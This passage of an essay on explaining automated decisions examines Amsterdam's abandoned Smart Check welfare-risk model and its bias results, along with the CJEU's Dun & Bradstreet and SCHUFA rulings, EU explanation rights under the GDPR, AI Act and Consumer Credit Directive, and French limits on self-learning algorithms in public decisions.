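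Two more questions would give Nadia the bank's entire model. Real models are much bigger, but outsiders who ask enough questions may still be able to copy one or infer private information about other people. Lenders would therefore have to limit the number of questions, and a few questions reveal little. Huang and Grote point out that a model might accept a white applicant only if he is a man, so that changing race alone or gender alone reveals nothing. Testing every combination of changes takes three questions for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

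Applicants must also know what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it affected his test results. Huang and Grote suggest giving people caseworkers who know the model, the law and the outcomes of earlier challenges. These caseworkers would know which questions to ask, as a doctor does when a patient has a headache. Huang and Grote admit that this would be expensive, and that knowledge of the model could help well-advised applicants to game it.

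Their proposal assumes that the model makes the decision alone. If a loan officer makes the final decision, Nadia would have to question the officer as well.

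## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an interpretable model that was abandoned

In 2019 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications so that the city could decide which to investigate. It was meant to avoid the faults of opaque systems like Rotterdam's. The city chose a type of model whose scores anyone can break down exactly, left out nationality and gender, tested for bias and consulted welfare recipients. In 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, then abandoned it that November.

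Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check in 2025. The city had given reporters the model and its documentation at the first request. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as its reporters know. The reporters had to trust the city, which could have made the numbers up, but the numbers largely matched the city's internal reports.

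Amsterdam caseworkers check every welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found something. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much must repay it. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

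### One curve for each input

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it adds up many small decision trees, but each tree may ask about only one input. The program can therefore merge all the trees about assets into a single curve, which gives a number of points for every level of assets. (The method also allows terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can read from a grid.) With 15 inputs, the calculation is

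Total = starting value + points for input 1 + … + points for input 15

As in the Rotterdam example, a formula then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24. The inputs included past benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The table uses made-up points to show how an official could read the score of an applicant called Ilse.

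| Ilse's file | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.05 |
| Received benefits before | +0.30 |
| Assets of €1,200 | −0.15 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.25 |
| The other twelve inputs together | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.40 |
| Score | 0.60, flagged |

Three addresses add 0.25 points for Ilse and everyone else who has three. If a single address is worth −0.10, with one address she would total 0.05, score 0.51 and avoid the flag. These figures come straight from the model, whereas SHAP and LIME compute an explanation afterwards. The effect on the final score varies because the formula flattens out at both ends. For someone with a total of 3, going from three addresses to one lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.93.

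The curve shows exactly how the number of addresses changes the model's score, but it isn't an exact measure of how addresses relate to problems with applications. If people with past claims also tend to have more addresses, training can assign most of the points to either fact. The curve also doesn't explain why people with three addresses had more problems with their applications.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

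The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well, and that an interpretable model usually does when the data are a table of meaningful facts. Many models fit such a table about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

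Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest from a long list of facts. A model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules in seconds and see that being young or male can count against a person. Such effects, and typing errors in the defendant's file, are harder to notice when the model is complex.

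The usual reply is that equally accurate interpretable models may not exist for text, images and other complex data. A curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects the prediction would be easy to read but useless, because whether that pixel belongs to a tumour depends on the pixels around it. Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and show which ones matched. That helps, but the user still can't follow how the network measured the resemblance.

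This reply offers little support to a welfare office, whose data are mostly tables. I find Rudin's argument persuasive for an office choosing between two models, but it doesn't settle whether the office should use a model at all.

### The bias and the reweighting

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that labelling a case "investigation-worthy" had involved subjective judgment. Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other characteristics can correlate with nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

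| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 100 | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 100 | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so each group could complain of bias. The share of applicants wrongly flagged equals the share flagged times the share of flags that are wrong. If a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were still wrong, lowering their wrongful flags to the Dutch rate of 13.7 per 100 applicants would mean flagging 41 in every 100 of them, compared with 34.6 for Dutch applicants. If the city instead flagged 34.6 per 100 in both groups, non-Dutch applicants would have 11.5 wrongful flags per 100, fewer than Dutch applicants.

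The city chose to equalise the number of wrongful flags per 100 applicants because it judged that the harm comes from needless investigations. This is a defensible moral choice, but an applicant could study all 15 curves without learning that the city had made it.

When the city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were also wrongly flagged more often than women. Investigators checked these flags, but the checks had no consequences for the applicants.

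The city then reweighted the training data by changing how much each old file counts. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files as worth investigating. If each of the 60 labelled non-Western files counts as 0.83 of a file and each of the other 40 as 1.25, both groups add up to 50. The Western files also balance if each of the 40 labelled files counts as 1.25 and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Training on the weighted files weakens the link between nationality and suspicion, even though nationality is not an input.

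In tests, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that it also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, a gap the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing two broad groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off.

### The live pilot

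Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. According to the register, an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

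Accounts of the human role differ. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction.

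| Method of selection | Nationality with more wrongful flags | Gender with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. More than half of the training files carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model that learns from such files produces scores that are far too high for ordinary applicants. If half the training files had the label, and the two populations were otherwise alike, the real odds for someone at the threshold would be

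(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

or a probability of about 9 percent. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Ilse could check every step of the sum that led to 0.60 and still believe that she had a 60 percent chance of needing an investigation, when the true figure would be nearer 10 percent.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but in a pilot this size, some of that gap may be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, an unbiased process would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The actual counts could make chance a more or less likely explanation. This uncertainty seems a good argument for the longer trial that the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted, though a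 longer trial would have put more applicants at risk of being wrongly flagged.

Using an interpretable model did not guarantee good record-keeping either. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test files. Its results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, although the conclusions were substantively the same. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than a staff member at choosing applications to investigate.

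### The clients' council and the decision to stop

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some inputs, including age, in response to its criticism. But after six months the council refused to participate further. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

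At that rate, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. The model was also meant to flag honest mistakes, so it might have found more cases than this, but the council's point about the other applicants still holds. Open Research Amsterdam, a city platform, lists the project as an example of citizen participation to which the council gave "valuable input". The input was valuable, but the council's main advice was to stop the project.

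The council's objection applies even to a score that can be explained. An official could have shown Ilse how the model calculated her score of 0.60, and she could have accepted every number and still asked why the city was scoring people who applied for help. To answer her, the city would need evidence that the problem was serious enough to justify the scoring, that the model reduced it, and that no less intrusive method would work. De Zwart suggested searching instead for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

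Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. De Koning said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It shelved the whole project in autumn 2024.

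Stopping the model returned selection to caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, but a city that wants to replace its caseworkers has to show that the replacement is better, and the pilot failed to show this. In a 2024 letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Unlike records of past suspicions, random checks can show how often each group's files contain problems.

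In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reported strikingly little evidence that these algorithms work.

### Justifying the whole system in public

The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that governments should concentrate on justifying the system rather than explaining its individual outputs. Pamuk lists five things that officials could justify:

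1. the outcome in a particular case
2. the decision rule or algorithm
3. the choice of what the system tries to optimise
4. how developers trained it to do so, and how well it does
5. its effects on different groups and on relations between them

Counterfactuals and disclosure of the model deal mainly with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in public, in terms that ordinary people can understand, and to face real consequences if they fail. Legislative scrutiny, public hearings, the media, protests and the courts would pressure them to do so. Pamuk considers legal compliance insufficient because a learned model creates new winners and losers, much as a new budget rule does.

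Pamuk's best example is the formula the British government used to assign grades after it cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. In Pamuk's account, the formula broke no law. But once officials explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, the public could connect these aims to the results. Protests followed, and two senior officials lost their posts.

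Amsterdam did part of what Pamuk asks. It published its aims, gave reasons for its definition of fairness and measured the effects on several groups. But the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and had no vote on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, complained that the city had never settled political questions such as what kinds of profiling it considered justified. A public debate in 2019 might have brought out the Participation Council's objection before the city spent the money.

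Suppose, though, that the debate had taken place and Amsterdam had voted for Smart Check with good reasons. Ilse is flagged, and investigators go through her bank statements and find nothing wrong. The city can tell her that every selection method makes mistakes, that it spreads them evenly and that the checks keep other people out of debt. This may fairly explain why the city accepts wrongful investigations, but it doesn't explain why she was selected or reveal that one of the three addresses recorded for her belongs to someone else. To learn both, she needs her file and her 15 point values.

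Pamuk accepts this limit and distinguishes the proposal from an individual's right to explanation. The more serious difficulty is political, because Pamuk allows officials to appeal to the partisan values of the government in power. Amsterdam had only around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, so a majority could hear the full case for investigating them, understand it and approve without losing anything itself. Ilse would then need rights that she could enforce without winning a vote.

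## The Dun and Bradstreet case: what European law requires to be explained

A mobile-phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells such assessments. She asked D&B how it had assessed her, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the main European ruling on what a company must explain to someone it has scored.

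### Winning a right and failing to enforce it

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, claiming that trade secrecy allowed it to disclose nothing further. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had told CK her score and that it weighted certain of her socio-demographic data equally, but the court found that this did not enable her to understand the score.

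Suppose a score is the simple average of three ratings out of 100, and the operator refuses anyone who scores below 50.

| Fact about the customer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Age | 80 |
| Neighbourhood | 20 |
| Eight months at her address | 35 |
| Score | 45, refused |

The three facts have equal weight, but the customer's age helped her and her neighbourhood hurt her most. A customer who knows only the weights can't tell which fact to dispute.

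CK's victory was final, but she still had to enforce it. The City Council of Vienna rejected her application to do so because it held that D&B had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert's list included the data D&B had used, the formula, the value it had given to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answers.

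CK had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her showed a very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether she had a right to find out if D&B's explanation was true, and what should happen if checking it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided a related one from Germany.

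### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Credit agencies could reply to anyone who invoked this article that they only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision.

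The German case tested that reply. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. According to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked what had gone into the score. In December 2023, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

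The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* reports that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a gap in protection that also worried the Court. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, only the bank would have to explain the logic, and it probably wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

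It is less clear how far the ruling applies to an office that runs its own model, where the gap doesn't arise because the same office holds the model and makes the decision. Hamburg's data protection authority read the ruling as covering AI-based decisions more generally, but IAPP objects that a score may be only one factor among several. The woman who was refused the hardship supplement would therefore do best to show that officials refuse nearly everyone who scores above 60 percent, but only the office has the figures that would prove this.

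### What the CJEU required

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The Court compared translations of the GDPR, in which the word that is "meaningful" in English is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and decided that the information must be all of these. It also reasoned that people can't properly exercise their rights to give their view on an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) creates a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result.

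A complex formula does not satisfy this right, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The printout of 150 conditions that Rotterdam's model could generate would surely fail. A company whose model is complex must still give an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release does not bind the Court.

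The judges also said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, suppose the rating for time at an address rises from 35 to 65 after three years. The company could tell the customer that her neighbourhood counted against her most, and that with three years at the same address she would have scored 55 and got the contract. She could understand this explanation without any mathematics. But if the company chooses which counterfactual to send, it can leave out the one that would give her grounds to complain.

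The Houston judge wanted teachers to have the means to check the calculation, whereas the CJEU held that the means to repeat it are not enough if the person can't understand it. D&B could meet both demands by sending CK a plain letter with the formula attached, which would let CK take the formula to an expert. The CJEU objected only to the "mere communication" of a formula. I think requiring both the letter and the formula would have been the better rule for simple scoring formulas, but the judgment does not require the formula.

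It also does not give CK the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted. The Court dealt with false explanations in a more limited way. Under a separate part of Article 15, she can see her personal data and check that they are correct. If the operator relied on a different profile from the one D&B had sent her, she is entitled to that profile too, and D&B must explain why the two results differ. This would settle the contradiction in her case, but it would not help someone whose credit agency sent a false explanation consistent with the refusal. That person would need a regulator or a court to inspect the agency's records.

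### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A credit-scoring formula could easily qualify. The CJEU ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal such a secret, or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

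National law can't settle in advance whether trade secrecy outweighs a person's right of access. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. A company can limit what it discloses to protect a secret, but it should not refuse to provide any information at all.

In Houston, the judge thought the remedy might be to stop using secret scores. The European procedure allows a score to stay in use and its formula to stay secret, because an official bound to confidentiality can examine the formula on the person's behalf. But CK then has to trust someone else's reading of it. The official also needs to be able to judge a scoring model, which the Vienna court could not do without appointing an expert.

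### What courts and regulators did next

The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what D&B had to send. By then more than five years had passed since CK won the right to an explanation.

Other people benefited more quickly. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade body. It warned that the standard was now high, that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that explanations had to address the individual case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to comply. In May an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

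In Germany, the regional court in Bayreuth went further. According to the editors' summary of LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how and with what weight, and cannot refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. People may also be entitled to damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 percent.

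An authority can also object to the scoring itself. In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided that an agency had violated a man's rights under Article 22 by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" and passing it on. The agency had also failed to tell him that an automated decision was involved or to explain its logic, but a better explanation would have corrected only that failure, not the Article 22 violation.

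In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a general economic statistic does not become personal data when a credit agency uses it to score someone, PPC Land reports. A man had sought the statistics used to calculate his score, arguing that they were his personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court held that only the score was personal data, but expressly left open whether the agency must disclose such statistics as part of the logic under Article 15(1)(h).

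Article 15(1)(h), which the CJEU quotes in its judgment, guarantees information about the logic "at least" where there is an automated decision of the kind that Article 22 covers. Someone who learns that she has a very poor score may want to correct it before she applies for a flat. She can see the score and the data about her, but the text does not clearly entitle her to information about the logic before a company has used the score against her.

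The GDPR may change. The European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments from November 2025, would narrow the definition of personal data. The Austrian data protection authority expected the negotiations to take at least two to three years (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). Rijo adds that the Commission tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, but the explainer, from October 2026, still describes that article as the law in force. It also links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber and gives fraud software deactivating a driver's account as an example of a typical automated decision.

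### Four provisions side by side

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers lending to consumers.

| Provision | Who can use it | What triggers it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone whose data an organisation processes | A request about a decision covered by Article 22 | Meaningful information about the logic, its significance and the expected consequences |
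| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone subject to the decision | A decision made solely by automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies. If the exception is contract or consent, a human must be available to intervene, and the person can respond and contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone affected by a decision that relies on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | Legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
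| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses | Any automated processing of personal data in the assessment | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, and a chance to respond |

The most important difference is that the GDPR's right applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whereas the two newer provisions also cover assisted decisions. Suppose an official reads the hardship claimant's file carefully, considers the 71 percent and then refuses her. She would probably have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. But Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle her to learn what part the model played and what else the official relied on, because the Act lists systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

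CK's position would be the reverse. A monthly phone contract is probably not consumer credit, and a plain average written by hand is probably not an AI system. The GDPR would still cover her, because it applies to automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. That seems right for loans, but the words "to the extent" leave room for Article 86 to apply where the Directive does not, for example when a landlord uses a credit score.

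The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check which date applies to the system in question.

### Can explanation methods meet the standard?

With a short formula like the invented one, a lender can read off the effect of each fact and write the letter without any special method. This applies to much of the market, since Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple models that their staff can work with.

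Complex models are harder to explain. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods against the AI Act. In their view, earlier work, including a 2024 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and others of what European law requires of explanations, did not systematically match methods to legal duties. For Article 86, they judged that an explanation must be faithful to the model, robust and short. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on several properties and divided each rating by 5. They gave resistance to manipulation half weight because they read the law as requiring it only partly. The total is the average of the three categories. Their ratings give these results for four of the methods.

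| Method | Faithful | Robust | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactuals (a program called DiCE) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues say that a high total does not prove compliance. The ratings are their own judgments, which they reached by reviewing the literature and revising first drafts from ChatGPT. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings themselves. If SHAP's two ratings for faithfulness fell from 5 to 3, its total would drop to 0.67, just below the total for anchors.

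SHAP arguably deserves a lower mark. Nadia's refusal showed that SHAP's figure for a fact can be much smaller than the change in the score if that fact were different. The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which a counterfactual does, despite its lower total, and SHAP's figures do not. LIME has a more basic legal problem, because a lender must explain the procedure it "actually applied" and LIME describes a second, simpler model that had no part in the decision.

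A sensible lender would therefore start with counterfactuals it has checked against its own model, and also list the data it used. This could satisfy the test the CJEU described, but it would not tell the applicant why a lender should consider how long she has lived at her address.

### Must the explanation include a justification?

Górski thinks it must. Explanation methods were built to help developers find bugs, and in studies Górski cites, lawyers did not know how to interpret the output. Even the source code and all the weights would not help a consumer who can't connect them to her own case, and Górski calls this kind of compliance a "regulatory fiction".

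The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone discovers a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the firing of her neurons or her passing thoughts during the hearing. Polish judges often follow an expert's opinion, but they can't just write that an expert decided the case. Górski believes that a bank which buys a credit score should likewise have to state the relevant facts, the legal and contractual terms, and the reasoning that connects these to the refusal.

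Górski finds some support for this in existing law. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain both the logic of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. Official guidelines on the GDPR, which the CJEU cited on other points, recommend telling people why the organisation considers each category of data relevant. Explaining this is already part of justifying the decision. In the invented example, the company would have to defend its use of the customer's neighbourhood, which might be difficult.

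Some read the law more narrowly. Before the judgment, an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights that a system applies to everybody, and Górski reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. According to the policy think tank CIPL (2024), the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, thought in the D&B case that companies need not disclose technical details that the person could not understand. The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding.

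The judgment establishes that a few general remarks are not enough, but there is still a strong case for a narrower reading of the right. Article 15 gives people access to information about what an organisation did with their data, so that they can use their other rights. The law on discrimination, consumer credit or public administration determines whether the organisation should have done it, and each of these areas has its own tests and exceptions. If every request for access required a legal defence of the decision, a data protection authority would have to judge whether thousands of refusals were reasonable, which is not its job. A private phone company may also be free to refuse a customer for a poor reason, as long as the reason is lawful.

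The wording of the judgment also favours this reading, because the "procedure actually applied" is a matter of historical fact. A bank could write an excellent justification for refusing Nadia, with all the relevant facts and terms, even if its model had refused her for some other reason. Górski suggests that language models could help to write such justifications, supported by logical rules because the models can invent facts. This would make the letters more readable, but it would also make it easier to produce respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the outcome. A justification can usefully supplement a faithful explanation, but it can't replace one.

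CK's case raises a further difficulty for the broad reading. D&B could explain her score, but the phone operator had refused her the contract. Only the operator could say why it demanded a good credit score from someone who wanted to spend €10 a month, yet her long legal fight was with D&B. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem for loans by placing the duty to explain on the lender, who makes the decision and can be asked to defend it. Górski's argument is therefore much more persuasive as a reading of that directive than of the GDPR.

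## France's limit on self-learning systems in public decisions

The European right to an explanation that CK relied on applies whatever kind of model a company uses. French law also restricts which algorithms a public authority may use. France's constitutional court ruled that an authority may not base a decision about someone solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018). Separately, authorities must disclose, on request, how an algorithm contributed to a decision, even if an official made the final decision. Authorities that use learned models can find it hard to comply with either rule.

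### What the Conseil constitutionnel decided

A 1978 law prohibited the French administration from making fully automated decisions about individuals. In 2018 the government wanted to relax this ban for mass decisions such as income tax calculations, and parliament agreed. A group of senators challenged the new law, arguing that self-learning algorithms would prevent the administration from knowing which rules it had applied.

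The court upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but set conditions for fully automated decisions. The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance. It must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If the person appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

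In paragraph 71, the court derives the limit on self-learning systems from a duty to explain. An authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm processed her case, and it can't do that if the rules changed without its knowledge.

The decision also bars authorities from relying solely on an algorithm if they cannot disclose how it works without revealing a legally protected secret. The judge in Houston mentioned giving up secret scores as a possible remedy, but France requires it, at least when no official takes part in the decision.

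### Four things an authority must disclose

The disclosure duty also covers decisions that an algorithm only partly determined. The details are in the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017). On request, an authority must tell the person, intelligibly and without breaching protected secrets:

1. how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
2. which data it processed and where they came from
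3. its parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
4. the operations it carried out

Suppose a town allocates nursery places by points. A family gets 10 points if both parents work, 5 if a sibling already attends, and 1 for each month on the waiting list. Samia's parents both work, she has no sibling at the nursery, and they have waited seven months, so she has 17 points. The last place went to a child with 19. The town then replaces the formula with a neural network trained on officials' past choices. The network scores Samia at 0.62 and the last successful child at 0.65.

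| The town must disclose | Points formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The total alone decided the order | The score alone decided the order |
| Data and sources | Employers' letters, nursery register, application date | The same, if the network uses nothing else |
| Parameters and weights | 10 + 0 + 7 = 17 | Thousands of learned weights, none of which belongs to one fact |
| Operations | Add the points and rank the children | Multiply, add and repeat through several layers |

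The town can answer the first two questions equally well for either system, but it has difficulty with the weights. In *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's rights ombudsman (the Défenseur des droits), the lawyer Winston Maxwell predicts that the exact weighting in a learned model "will remain a mystery" and that explanation methods can only approximate it.

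The town's computer stores every weight exactly, and the town could print them all, but no weight gives the effect of both parents working, because that effect depends on the rest of the file. Nadia's loan refusal had the same problem, since SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual gave three different figures for the effect of her default. The decree does not specify which kind of figure an authority should report.

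The town can give Samia's parents a full description of the network's operations, which nobody could follow, or a one-line description, which would explain nothing about her case.

An authority can use some learned models in individual decisions and still comply with the transparency rules. Amsterdam's Smart Check learned its rules from old cases, yet the city could have listed the points for each of an applicant's 15 inputs. An authority cannot comply when the effect of each fact depends on many others, which can also happen with handwritten rules. The ombudsman therefore goes too far in concluding that the transparency rules call into question any use of learned models in individual decisions, even to assist an official.

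Complexity is not the main reason people fail to get answers, though. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes requests about 14 algorithms, some as simple as the one in a metro turnstile. Only six requests received a substantive reply, and only one led to a disclosure, in which the employment agency Pôle emploi sent the code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails.

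### Does freezing a model avoid the ban?

Most models in this field stop learning before anyone uses them. Rotterdam's model, for example, changed only when developers retrained it. A model that has stopped learning can't revise its own rules, so the ban, as the court worded it, does not apply to it.

The requirement that the authority define its rules in advance is harder to interpret. A frozen model's rules exist in advance, but if a manager approves 500 decision trees after looking at their error rate, it is debatable whether the authority has defined those rules or merely accepted them. Ministers also approve tax formulas that specialists wrote, but the specialists can usually say why they chose each term.

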